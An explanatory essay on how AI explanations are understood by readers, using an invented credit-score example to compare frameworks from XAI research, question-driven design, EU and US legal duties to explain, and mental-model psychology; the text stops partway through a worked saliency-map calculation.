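# Making AI explanations understood: from machine output through display to the user's mental model

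## From machine output to a reader's understanding

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. The aim is about as old as practical AI. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could print the chain of rules behind its advice. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies review of research on people working alongside AI, reports that such traces raised users' trust and gave them some insight into the reasoning. But the traces rested on a narrow idea of what makes a good explanation. Even a correct account of a system's reasoning can leave readers confused or confident in a wrong interpretation.

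For example, suppose a credit system starts every applicant at 50 points and gives one applicant a final score of 38. Missed payments took off 14 points, high card use took off 6, and a long credit history added 8. The display correctly shows the score and, beneath it, three labelled bars (−14, −6 and +8), but it leaves out the starting 50.

A loan officer who uses the system every day remembers that the baseline is 50, checks that 50 − 14 − 6 + 8 = 38, and sees that missed payments account for most of the lost points. The applicant has never seen the system before. Without the baseline, she reads 38 as an exam mark out of 100 and assumes she has lost 62 points. Since the bars show a net loss of only 12, she concludes that the lender deducted another 50 for reasons it is withholding.

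### The parts and their names

An *explanation* is information about why or how a system produced an output. In this example, the explanation is the three bars, which are *faithful*, meaning that they match what the system computed. The *display* is everything that presents the output and explanation to the user: text, charts, layout, timing and controls. The missing 50 is a fault in the display. *Interpretability* is how well a particular reader can tell what the display means, so the same bars are easy for the officer to interpret but nearly impossible for the applicant.

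The applicant's own assumptions did as much harm as the designer's omission. She used a *schema*, a general pattern in memory that people use to recognise and fill in what they see. Hers was the exam mark, which is out of 100 even when the maximum isn't printed. She combined this schema with the bars to build a *mental model*, a working picture of how this particular system behaves. Her model was that the lender makes secret deductions. The officer's mental model includes a starting score, so the officer hardly notices that the display lacks one.

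*Understanding* means being able to predict a system's behaviour, account for it and judge its limits, as shown by a test. The choice of test question matters a good deal, because some questions don't expose a misreading. Both readers will say 52 if asked what the score would be without the deduction for missed payments. But if asked what an applicant would score with none of the three entries on file, the officer will say 50, while the applicant will say 100 because she thinks everyone starts there. Asking her whether she understood would not help much, since that measures *perceived understanding*, how well people say they understand, and she may feel that she has worked out exactly what the lender is doing.

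An explanation can succeed or fail in what the system or a tool provides, in how the display presents it, and in what the reader makes of it. Researchers have studied these three stages very unevenly. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a dissertation from Delft University of Technology, separates the generation, communication and reception of explanations, and cites an estimate that fewer than 1 percent of studies in the field test how well explanations work on people.

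Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, describes the same chain using two terms from knowledge management research. An analyst "reads" sense from the data, the model and the output, then "gives" sense to someone else through an interface, and that person reads it again through their own mental model. That person may not take the meaning the analyst intended, and two people may take different meanings from the same display. Zhong proposes this as a conceptual scheme and does not test it in an experiment. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, provide some experimental support for the reader's part in the chain. They studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that counted most towards a system's answer. According to their theory, people who get no explanation expect the AI to decide as they would themselves. People who get one compare it with the explanation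 they would have given, and adjust their expectations according to how similar the two are. In a preregistered user study, the theory matched participants' predictions of the AI's classifications. The study covered only image classification, but the credit applicant does something similar when she compares the lender's three bars with the reasons she would have expected.

Computer scientists often use "interpretability" for a property of the model, with no particular reader in mind. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) collects the competing definitions. In one of the best known, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls a model interpretable if its form is restricted in a way that makes it useful to somebody or keeps it in line with what experts know about the subject, for example that effects add up. The invented credit system would easily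 meet this definition because it only adds and subtracts a few numbers, but that simplicity did not help the applicant.

Some definitions fall between the two uses. Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues (*Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability*, 2023) treat a model as interpretable if it meets at least one of three conditions: someone can put its computation into words, its parameters have a clinical meaning, or its presentation lets a clinician explore how outputs change with inputs. The third condition makes the display part of the definition. Zhong finds no consensus on how the main terms relate. Some researchers hold that interpretable models are explainable by default, others hold the reverse, and a third group uses the two words interchangeably. Much of the apparent disagreement in the field is over terminology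 and disappears once the terms are translated, but the main accounts differ in substance on how a reader gets from information to understanding.

### Disclosing and then clarifying

In 2021 Ruben Verhagen, Mark Neerincx and Myrthe Tielman proposed an account, in stages, of how a robot or software agent can become understandable to the people who work in a team with it. On their account, the system can first disclose information about itself, such as its goals, decisions, actions and intended users. Disclosure answers "what" questions and makes an incomprehensible system interpretable. The system can then clarify what it has disclosed by giving causes and showing how one element depends on another, which answers "how" and "why" questions and makes the system understandable.

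In one example, a robot and a human search a collapsed house for victims. If the robot heads for the kitchen without sending a message, its partner has no information about why. If the robot sends a message saying the team should search the kitchen, the partner can guess that it has detected something urgent there. If the message adds that the robot's sensors show two trapped people, the partner no longer has to guess. The last two cases differ mainly in mental effort. With disclosure alone, the human has to work out the meaning and the connections, which clarification supplies.

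Users can infer the wrong reasons, as the three researchers show with another case. A robot discloses that it will save all children first but leaves out the reason, which is a norm that children are the most vulnerable. Its partner might conclude that the area has many children and few adults. Oddly, this still counts as interpretation under the researchers' definition, which requires only that users can assign "subjective meanings" to what a system discloses, whether or not those meanings are right. The credit applicant's reading of her display counts too. The researchers acknowledge that their framework also leaves out users who wrongly believe they understand the system. This is a serious omission for a designer, since such users have no reason to ask for more clarification.

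Still, the distinction matters in practice. Verhagen and his coauthors argue that disclosure is enough for some kinds of control. A partner who knows only that the robot plans to search the kitchen can overrule it and send it to the basement, or accept the plan and order it to go in first. To dispute the decision properly, the partner also needs to know the reason for it. Someone who knows that the robot chose the kitchen because two people are trapped there can object that a baby is trapped in the basement, check whether the reasoning is sound, and predict what the robot will do the next time it detects someone.

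In 2021 these were claims with suggested experiments. A follow-up by the same group, also in Verhagen's dissertation, tested part of the idea online with 72 people, who carried out simulated search and rescue tasks with a virtual robot. The robot either stayed silent, disclosed what it was doing, also explained why, or adapted its messages to time pressure and relevance. In general, communication improved trust in the robot and understanding of it, with no sign of extra workload. Where human and robot depended heavily on each other, only the robot that explained itself gave people better awareness of the situation than the silent one. This mildly supports the view that giving reasons adds something to disclosure. The support is mild because the explaining robot was compared with the silent one rather than the disclosing one, and because people also relied more on the robot when it explained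 itself, which is a gain only to the extent that the robot is reliable.

### Meaning beside mechanism

Broniatowski (2021) gives a different account, based on the psychology of memory. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that a reader forms two distinct mental representations of a system's output. One describes the mechanism that produced the output. The other captures what the output means, given what the system is for and what the reader wants. Broniatowski calls the first an explanation and the second an interpretation, so both terms refer to something in the reader's mind. The underlying theory holds that people take in the *gist* of information, its simple bottom-line meaning, at the same time as its exact wording or numbers, and do not derive one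 from the other.

When a car's software detects irregularities in the flow of fuel, it turns on the check-engine light. That detection is the mechanism, and the meaning for the driver is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. A driver who has never heard of fuel flow can still act correctly on the light, while one who has read a precise description of the fault may not know whether it is safe to drive home.

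In Broniatowski's rental example, which is closer to the credit case, an algorithm recommends rejecting a prospective tenant. An analyst can explain the mechanism by putting the applicant's data into the model's equation, calculating the predicted probability of success, and showing that it falls below the threshold. The meaning is that the applicant has no rental history and should establish one. The applicant can understand this without knowing anything about machine learning, but does need to know why landlords care about rental histories.

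The engineer Jens Rasmussen described technical systems as a ladder of levels, and Broniatowski draws one for a system that recommends loans. The recommendation is at the top, followed by the credit score, the neural network that computes it, the computation, and the physical machine. A person moves down the ladder by asking "how?" and up by asking "why?" In the invented example, the three bars are one step down from the score. Suppose the designer now fixes the display by printing the starting value of 50. The applicant can do the sum and see that there were no secret deductions. She still does not know whether 38 gets her the loan, because that question is a step up from the score and more detail about the deductions cannot answer it.

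Broniatowski suggests that systems that help users make meaningful decisions may be less explainable, and that more explainable systems may help less with those decisions, at least for users without training in data science. A display that helps a developer find a bug could be unsuitable for an applicant, even if every number on it is correct.

NIST took up the distinction in its framework for managing AI risks, which is now under revision. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from that framework, transparency covers what happened in the system, explainability covers how the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it reached that decision and what that means to the user. Verhagen and his coauthors group "how" and "why" under clarification. In the kitchen example, clarifying the decision conveys both its cause and its meaning, because the two trapped people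 are what the sensors detected and also the reason to hurry. With the check-engine light, the cause and the meaning are separate, so a driver who learns the cause still doesn't know what it means for him.

There is little direct evidence that the two representations are separate. In *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020) asked 43 people to try prototype systems that build machine-learning models automatically and rate the experience. They then grouped ratings that rose and fell together. Ratings about making sense of the results formed one group, and ratings about how the system had arrived at them formed another. The two groups correlated only weakly (0.33, where 1 is a perfect correlation). People who did better on tests of numeracy and reflective thinking reported making better sense of the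 output, but these scores did not help predict how well they felt able to explain it.

That fits the theory, but the study is small, with 43 people for 39 combined questions, and one question, about explaining the reasoning behind predictions, belonged to both groups. It also relied on people's own accounts of their experience, collected afterward. The results can suggest that sense-making and explaining are different things, but they cannot show that the two happen in parallel. Broniatowski bases that claim on an older and larger body of experiments about how people remember texts and numbers, few of which involved an AI system.

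### Understanding now and understanding later

The National Academies distinguish display transparency from explanation by timing. *Display transparency* means showing in real time what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. It supports *situation awareness*, which the National Academies, following the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, define as perceiving what is around one, comprehending what it means and projecting what comes next. Explanations, in their scheme, mostly describe the reasoning behind decisions the system has already made. In a fast-moving operation, nobody has the attention to absorb an explanation, so its main benefit comes later, when the operator's improved mental model supports situation awareness on the next occasion.

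The committee presents this as its opinion and limits it to settings where time is short. Where people have time to read, it expects both display transparency and explanations to influence the decision directly. A credit refusal is one such case, because the applicant can study the letter for a week and will probably use it to decide whether to appeal, pay off a card or apply elsewhere.

The division is hard to maintain even in fast settings. The National Academies themselves cite a 2016 experiment in which Mercado and colleagues varied how much an intelligent agent revealed to its operator. Adding the agent's reasoning improved the decision at hand, raising correct use of its advice by 11 percent and correct rejection of it by 12 percent. The robot's remark about two trapped people is also a reason, and it takes a second to read. The division seems to work better as a rule about how much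 a person can absorb in the moment than as a rule about which kinds of information to show.

The committee also reports that researchers disagree about when to give users information about a system. Some think real-time display will become more important with systems that keep learning, because users' mental models will go out of date. Others think operators under pressure will be too overloaded to evaluate the system, so the information has to come beforehand in training and briefings, or afterwards in reviews.

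### A sequence, or both at once?

The accounts of Verhagen and Broniatowski differ on whether understanding comes in a sequence or meaning and mechanism form in parallel. If it comes in a sequence, readers first learn what the system has done, give it a provisional meaning, and then correct and deepen that meaning as they learn the reasons. If meaning and mechanism form in parallel, readers have a bottom line from the first glance, and later reasons add to a different representation and may leave the bottom line unchanged. The National Academies' account is compatible with either view.

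A designer who believes in the sequence will build the explanation in layers, showing the score first, then the deductions, and perhaps a fuller account behind a button. The designer can drop the later layers when the user is busy. Verhagen and his coauthors propose this for a rescue drone, which would disclose without clarifying when its operator is under time pressure. If users fail to understand, the designer will naturally add more clarification.

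On the parallel account, that remedy may well fail, because a reader can know as much about the mechanism as she can use and still not know what the output means. The designer should write two pieces of content and test them separately. One tells the applicant what a score of 38 means for her loan and what she could do about it. The other shows how the points add up, for the applicant if she wants it and for the officer or auditor who needs it. The first must appear on the same screen as the score, because the applicant will take 38 for a failing exam mark as soon as she sees it.

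An experiment could separate the two views fairly cleanly. One group would see only the score, a second the score and the deductions, a third the score and a plain statement of what it means for the loan, and a fourth all three. Each group would then answer one question about how the score arose and another about what the applicant should expect and do next. If the sequence is right, adding the deductions should improve answers to both questions. If the parallel account is right, the deductions should improve answers to the first but have little effect on the second. The 72-person robot study comes closest to this design, but it varied disclosure and reasons without separating mechanism from meaning.

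The parallel account seems safer to design for now. If it is wrong, the explanation includes one redundant sentence about what the score means. If a designer relies on the sequence and it is wrong, people who can list every deduction may still not know what their score means for them. The kitchen case suggests that the choice will often matter little, because the cause of an output is often also what the user cares about. The choice matters more for scores, warning lights and probabilities, where a number or signal comes between the cause and what the user cares about.

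## Deciding what the reader must understand

A reader may need the reasons for an output, its meaning, or both, depending on what they have to decide. An instruction such as "make the credit system transparent" doesn't specify which, so a designer can't build a display from it or check a finished one against it. The designer can make the instruction usable by turning it into a list of questions that a particular reader must be able to answer correctly.

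Suppose the lender in the invented credit example approves anyone who scores 42 or more. The applicant scored 38, four points short, so the lender refuses her.

### Step 1: Name the reader and the decision

The applicant must decide whether to contest the refusal, change something and reapply, or borrow elsewhere. She has days to decide and may never see another letter like this one. The loan officer must decide whether to let the refusal stand, override it, or ask for more documents. The officer makes that choice many times a week, with a few minutes for each case.

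How much detail a useful answer needs depends on the decision the reader has to make. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM about what people wanted to know about the AI products they used. One worked on a supply-chain tool that predicts delays. Its users wanted to know the reason for a predicted delay because their next step depended on it. Nobody can do anything about a storm, but a quick phone call may resolve a smaller problem. An answer like "the risk of delay is high on this route" would not have helped them choose what to do, even if it was accurate.

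The decision a reader faces is a better guide to what they must understand than their job title. Liao and colleagues found that people's questions also varied with their motive, the stage of use, the type of data, the stakes, the time pressure, and how much they knew about AI and the field. Even two applicants refused by the same lender can need different information. One believes the missed payments belong to somebody else and needs to know which records the lender used. Another accepts the record but wants to reapply in the spring, so she needs to know what would raise her score by four points. If the lender can't tell which applicant it is writing to, it has to include both pieces of information.

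### Step 2: Collect their questions

Designers can start from an existing list. To build the XAI Question Bank, Liao and colleagues surveyed techniques for explaining machine-learning models and worked out which questions each technique could answer. They added questions about a system's data, output and performance, which gave nine categories. With wording from the invented example, these are:

- *Input*: What past loans did the lender build the system from?
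- *Output*: What does the score mean, and what can I do with it?
- *Performance*: How often is the system wrong?
- *How*: How does it score applicants in general?
- *Why*: Why did this applicant get 38?
- *Why not*: Why didn't she get 42?
- *What if*: What would she score with a lower card balance?
- *How to be that*: What is the smallest change that would get her approved?
- *How to still be this*: How much could an approved applicant's record change before she lost the approval?

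The researchers put the categories on cards and asked the designers which ones came up with their users. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, and 124 of them fitted a category. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 that made sense only for one product. The remaining 24 were about topics such as how the system changes over time, what a term means, and how other people had fared with the system.

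"Why" questions came up for every product and often ranked at the top, usually because a result had surprised someone. People then often wanted to know why they hadn't got the result they expected, which the available techniques explained badly. One designer complained that a standard tool could report that a garment would not sell because it was boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would have done better. The designers repeatedly ranked questions about performance, including how sure the system was, at the bottom. Several dismissed confidence scores because users could not tell what to do with them. They thought users really wanted to know whether the system was good enough for a given purpose.

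Only three of the 170 questions were of the "what if" or "how to be that" kind, but it would be a mistake to drop those categories on that evidence. Few commercial products offered such answers at the time, people seldom ask for something they have never seen, and the designers thought of uses once the cards raised the subject. The designers were also speaking for their users, and they all worked for one company, mostly on analytics and decision-support tools. A refused applicant, by contrast, may well care most about the smallest change that would get her approved.

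The bank is weakest on questions from people who want to dispute a system rather than use it. Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2020) help fill that gap in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* They extracted the user questions stated or implied in 222 papers and grouped them by the quality each paper promoted, such as explainability, accountability or scrutability. Work on explainability mostly assumes a user who wants to use the system better and typically asks, "why does the system think I want this?" Work on accountability assumes a critic who asks how fair the decisions are. Work on scrutability and on letting users correct a system's errors adds questions such as "what does the system do for other people?" and "how can I tell it that it was wrong?" The applicant who suspects an error in her file needs an answer to that last question, which a designer working only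 from techniques for explaining predictions could easily miss.

Eiband and colleagues point out that researchers often wrote such questions without asking any users. Both collections are therefore prompts for interviews with applicants and officers. Liao and colleagues suggest having users sort the cards.

Interviews also miss questions that people don't think to ask. The applicant in the invented example will never ask what score everyone starts from, because she assumes it is 100. A designer can find such misunderstandings by showing a rough draft to a few people and asking them to explain it in their own words. The designer can then add a question to the list for each misreading.

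In a sequel, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) based a whole design process on user questions, from the first interviews to evaluation. They argue that general guidelines may be too coarse, because what people need explained varies with the user, the product and the moment of use. Questions also help designers, who know what users need, work with engineers, who know what the model can provide. The two groups often have little knowledge in common, and they can agree on "explainability" while meaning different things. That is harder to do with a specific question such as "what is the smallest change that would get her approved?" The researchers developed the process in workshops with 11 volunteers and demonstrated it on a tool that predicts adverse events in healthcare. This shows that a team can follow the process, but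 a comparison with other methods would be needed to show that readers end up understanding more.

### Step 3: Sort the questions by level

A raw list will be long and lopsided. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) offers a way to sort it, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, comprehending and projecting). In SAFE-AI, level 1 covers what the system did or decided, including its inputs and outputs. Level 2 covers why it did so and what that means in terms of the system's goals. Level 3 covers what it will do next, what it would do in a similar case, and what a different outcome would have required.

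The question bank starts from what people ask, while Sanneman and Shah start from what a person needs to know for the task, whatever their role. Sorting questions into levels shows the designer which levels have no questions. It also gives the designer a reason to cut questions that don't inform a decision, since Sanneman and Shah cite human-factors evidence that irrelevant or excessive information can confuse people and add to their workload.

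Understanding one level does not replace understanding another, as the invented example shows. At level 2, the main reason for the low score is missed payments. An applicant who knows only this may conclude that she must wait years for the missed payments to drop off her record. At level 3, she learns that she is four points short and that high card use took off six, so if paying down the card removes that deduction, she will score 44 and the lender will approve her. She cannot work this out from the three bars, because they do not include the pass mark.

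Sanneman and Shah deliberately limit their framework to awareness of the AI system, which they treat as one part of a person's awareness of the whole situation. At Level 2, meaning depends on the system's goals, whereas in Broniatowski's account it also depends on what the reader wants. The limit matters for the applicant because much of what she wants to know lies outside the system, so the lists below have an extra row.

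| | Refused applicant | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: what happened | Did the lender refuse me? Which of my records did it use? | What does the system recommend? Is any record missing or out of date? |
| Level 2: why, and what it means | What score does everyone start from, and what is the pass mark? What cost me the most points? | What took off the most points? Which relevant facts does the system ignore? How often do people with this score repay? |
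| Level 3: what next, what if | What is the smallest change that would get me approved? How soon would it count? | Would the recommendation change without the missed payment that the applicant disputes? For what kinds of applicant does the system tend to be wrong? |
| Outside the system | How do I correct an error or appeal, and by when? | When may I override the system, and what must I record? |

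Both lists include the question of what took the most points off the score. The applicant's other questions concern her own case and what she can do about it. Several of the officer's are about how the system behaves across many cases, because the officer has to judge when to distrust it. The question of "how sure" belongs mainly on the officer's list, and it has two levels. The repayment rate helps the officer interpret this score, and knowing where the system errs helps the officer predict its next mistake.

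The designer should also write down the correct answer to each question at this point, which often shows that the question is badly put. For example, "Which deduction caused the refusal?" has two right answers. Without the deduction for missed payments the applicant would have scored 52, and without the deduction for card use she would have scored 44. Either change would have got her the loan. The designer has to decide whether the reader needs to know which deduction was larger or which change would have been enough, and ask that instead. Once the answers are settled, the questions can also be used to test readers' understanding. Sanneman and Shah suggest interrupting people at work to ask them such questions.

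### Step 4: Decide what cannot wait

Some answers must reach the reader with the output, while others can come in training, in a reference page or on request. The designers whom Liao and colleagues interviewed expected questions about the training data and the general purpose of the output early on, when people were getting to know a system, and questions about particular results in daily use. One doubted that busy doctors would stop during work to read about the AI, but thought they would probably want some confirmation of how it made decisions. Another reported that added explanation disrupted the smooth workflow that the doctors valued most. Sanneman and Shah similarly note that workload limits how much a person can take in and how often.

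For a regular user, a good rule is to show on screen whatever varies from case to case. The officer needs to see at once that a record is missing, or that the recommendation depends on a payment the applicant disputes. The starting score, the pass mark, the facts the system ignores and the kinds of case it gets wrong stay the same for every applicant, so the officer can learn them beforehand and look them up when in doubt. The display should still flag a case of a kind the system often gets wrong, because the officer may have learned about such cases months ago and not recognise this one.

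This rule fails for the applicant, who is untrained and will see the display once. The starting score and the pass mark never change, but she needs them beside her score to avoid misreading it. The constant 50 is therefore among the most important numbers on her screen, though it would only clutter the officer's. The appeal deadline is equally urgent, because missing it may be irreversible. A fuller account of how the lender built the system can go behind a link.

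### What the law requires the reader to be able to do

Legal duties belong on the list even if no reader asks about them, but they are rarely specific enough to design from. Eiband and colleagues observe that the "right to explanation" comes from ethical and moral reflection and often lacks detail on how to help users in practice. A designer has to translate each duty into questions, as with any other request for transparency.

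#### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The most demanding duty towards the applicant comes from a case much like hers. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer relied on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU held in case C-203/22 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (press release *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* reports that the information must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. It must also describe the procedure and principles so that people can understand which of their personal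 data the company used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). A company that considers some of this information a trade secret must inform an authority or court, which then balances the interests.

The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to comply. It suggested that it might suffice to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. In the invented example, one sentence could do this: "With lower card use you would have scored 44, and we approve applicants at 42." EU law therefore gives some support to answering "what if" questions, which hardly anyone asked in the IBM interviews.

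This rule may still apply to a lender if a loan officer reviews the score before the letter is sent. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers both readers, through different articles. It treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, though a scorecard whose points people set entirely by hand may not count as an AI system. This example assumes that the invented lender used machine learning to derive its points from past loans.

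Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover such things as the expected accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 concerns the people the deployer assigns to oversee the system, here the loan officer. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and decide when to disregard or override it. These requirements come close to the officer's list in the table.

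Article 86 lets people such as the applicant obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it, so the applicant also needs to understand how much the system decided and how much a person did. The article does not mention challenging the decision, but *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must make an effective challenge possible.

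In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the Act, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, from 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of regulated products. A private lender's system that is on the market before the rules apply will come under them only if its design later changes significantly.

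Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. It is therefore doubtful that an applicant can rely on it before December 2027. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. It may matter most where a person really makes the decision with the system's help, since the GDPR right concerns automated decisions. For now, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling is the safer basis for a lender's requirements.

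#### The US duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. It is not enough for the lender to say that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The reasons must be factors that the system actually scored. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

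"Missed payments; high card use" would probably satisfy this duty in the invented example. The applicant could then give a thin answer to "why?" but could not answer "what if?", and she would still believe that she started from 100. Another statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps a little. If a lender uses a credit score in refusing someone on the basis of a credit report, it must disclose the score and the range of possible scores. She would at least learn whether 38 was out of 100.

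#### No duty to test

None of these rules requires anyone to test whether readers understand. Similarly, under the new Article 4 introduced by the 2026 amendment and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations must support their staff's AI literacy but are explicitly not required to guarantee any individual a specific level of it.

However, a test would be more useful to a lender under the EU rules than under the US rules. A lawyer can check a US notice by reading it, because the duty concerns what the notice contains. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling and Article 14 describe what a person should be able to do afterwards, such as challenge a decision or interpret an output correctly. A lender can claim that its letter achieves this, and a court can judge the wording, but the lender can only find out whether applicants understand the letter by asking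 them. If most of them still believe that they lost 62 points after reading it, the letter has not enabled them to understand the decision.

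## How readers make sense of what they see

In the invented credit example, the applicant held part of her mistaken belief about the 62 points before she opened the letter. Psychologists have long studied how people combine what they see with what they already expect, and some of the most useful evidence predates modern AI.

### Taking the bottom line from a number

Broniatowski's view that meaning and mechanism form in parallel is based on fuzzy-trace theory. According to this theory, people keep an exact, or *verbatim*, record of what they see and may form several gists of it, some cruder than others.

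His example is a weather model that learns from records of hourly rainfall at a beach and predicts a probability distribution for rain in a given hour. A beachgoer may remember the shape of the curve or an exact percentage. At the same time, she uses what she already knows to sort the forecast into one of two categories: essentially no chance of rain, or some chance. She thinks the beach is fun only when it's dry, so she goes if there seems to be essentially no chance of rain. A meteorologist who can also read the model's equations might recognise an approaching cold front, decide that rain is a real possibility, and do something else that day.

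People prefer to base decisions on the crudest gist that still separates their options. With numbers, they often start by distinguishing some from none. If every option offers some of what they want, they compare more with less, and they use exact values only if that doesn't separate the options either. A score of 38 belongs to no obvious category, so the applicant used exam marks to interpret it. With the pass mark of 42 printed beside it, the applicant can read the score as "just short", which is a reason to reapply.

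She may still remember all three bars perfectly. People can recognise exact details even though they prefer to base decisions on the gist. Memory experiments contradicted parts of an older view that schemas impose their structure on everything people remember.

Experts rely on gist more than novices do, at least in their own field, according to the research that Broniatowski reviews. NASA engineers planning cargo launches sorted options into "costly" and "costless". Physicians may prescribe antibiotics to a very sick patient even when a bacterial infection is unlikely, because they judge it better to be safe than sorry. Experts also have better gists. Broniatowski imagines several models that each sort online behaviour into two equally common classes. One is right 52.4 percent of the time and another 26.7 percent. A novice would prefer the first, but an expert would see that it is hardly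 better than tossing a coin, and that reversing every answer of the second would make it right 73.3 percent of the time.

People also differ in how much they can get from exact information. Numerate people better understand percentages and fractions, and people who enjoy mental effort give more consistent answers when the same risk is worded differently. Skilled readers with relevant background knowledge find the gist of a text even when its causal structure is unclear. Broniatowski concludes that interpretability can only be measured for a particular audience. A lender that tests its letter on its own analysts will therefore learn very little about how applicants will understand it.

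### Building a working model of a device

A gist is enough for a single decision, but someone who works with a system every day also needs a mental model to predict what it will do. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a 1983 book chapter, Norman describes how poor these models usually are. He watched experienced users solve arithmetic problems on calculators while thinking aloud, then questioned them about their methods and the machines. They pressed the clear button several times before each new problem, even on calculators that did not need clearing. One person was reluctant to press it in the middle of a problem, unsure whether it would also erase the stored results.

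Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people have trouble "running" them in their heads, and that people confuse similar devices. He also thought calculator users were sensible to press the clear button an extra time, because "always clear twice" works on every calculator and saves them from remembering how the machines differ.

A loan officer who uses one scoring system every day doesn't need to see the starting score on screen. But an officer who returns after three months may have forgotten it, and one who uses two systems may apply one system's starting score to the other.

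In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) tested how much a better mental model helps people operate a panel of switches, buttons and lights. Forty people learned ten procedures for making one of the lights flash, two for normal running and eight for malfunctions. Half of them learned the steps by rote. The other half first studied a diagram and a story about how the panel worked. In the story, the panel fired the phasers of the starship *Enterprise*, and power flowed through an energy booster into two accumulators, either of which could supply the phaser bank. Both groups then had identical training.

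| | Learned the model first | Learned by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses a week later | 79% | 71% |
| Use of a shortcut where one existed, a week later | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

Learning the model took 1,141 seconds and saved about 760 seconds in the rest of the training, so training took longer overall. The benefits came afterwards, especially when people had to work something out. In a second experiment, ten other people had to discover the procedures for themselves. On their first run through the malfunctions, those who had learned the model tried about 9 actions per malfunction, compared with about 23 for those who hadn't. In the first experiment, however, people who had learned the model were more likely to conclude wrongly that the device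 could not work and to give up without pressing the firing button.

Although the story was fictional, it helped because people could infer from it what to press. Kieras, in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, later concluded that information about a system's overall function and general principles was unimportant for making such inferences. By that standard, the pass mark helps the applicant because she can infer from it what to change, which she couldn't do from a paragraph about how the lender trained its model.

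This seems to conflict with Broniatowski's view that people understand an output through the system's purpose. But Kieras and Bovair gave everyone the same goal, which was to make a light flash. The applicant has to choose her own goal, so she also needs to know what her score means.

### Expecting the system to decide as we would

People who have never seen a system at work still need some starting model of it. Yang and colleagues propose that they use themselves, and they turned this idea into a formula for photo-labelling systems that come with saliency maps. After seeing map e on photo x, the reader believes that the system chose label c with probability

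P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) ÷ Σ [p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x)]

P(c | x) is the *prior*, the probability that the reader gave to label c before seeing the map. The *likelihood*, p(e | c, x), measures how well the map fits the explanation she would have given for that label herself. The sum runs over all the possible labels, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The likelihood falls as the two explanations become less alike:

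p(e | c, x) = λ × exp(−λ(1 − s))

The similarity s is 1 if the two maps highlight the same areas in the same proportions, and 0 if they don't overlap. It equals the sum of the products of the two maps' values in each area, divided by the product of the maps' lengths (a map's length is the square root of the sum of its squared values). The number λ controls how strongly a mismatch counts against a label, and the researchers estimated it from their data.

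Take an invented photo of a husky in the snow. The reader can see that it is a husky, so her prior is 0.8 for "husky" and 0.2 for "wolf". Suppose the photo has just two areas, the animal and the snow. To justify "husky" she would highlight only the animal, which gives the map (1, 0). To justify "wolf" she would highlight the snow and, a little less, the animal: (0.75, 1). The system's map highlights only the snow: (0, 1). Its similarity to her husky map is 0, and its similarity to her wolf map is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. With λ = 2, the calculation is:

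- Husky: the likelihood is 2 × exp(−2) = 0.27. Multiplied by the prior of 0.8, this gives 0.22.
- Wolf: the likelihood is 2 × exp(−0.4) = 1.34. Multiplied by the prior of 0.2, this gives 0.27.

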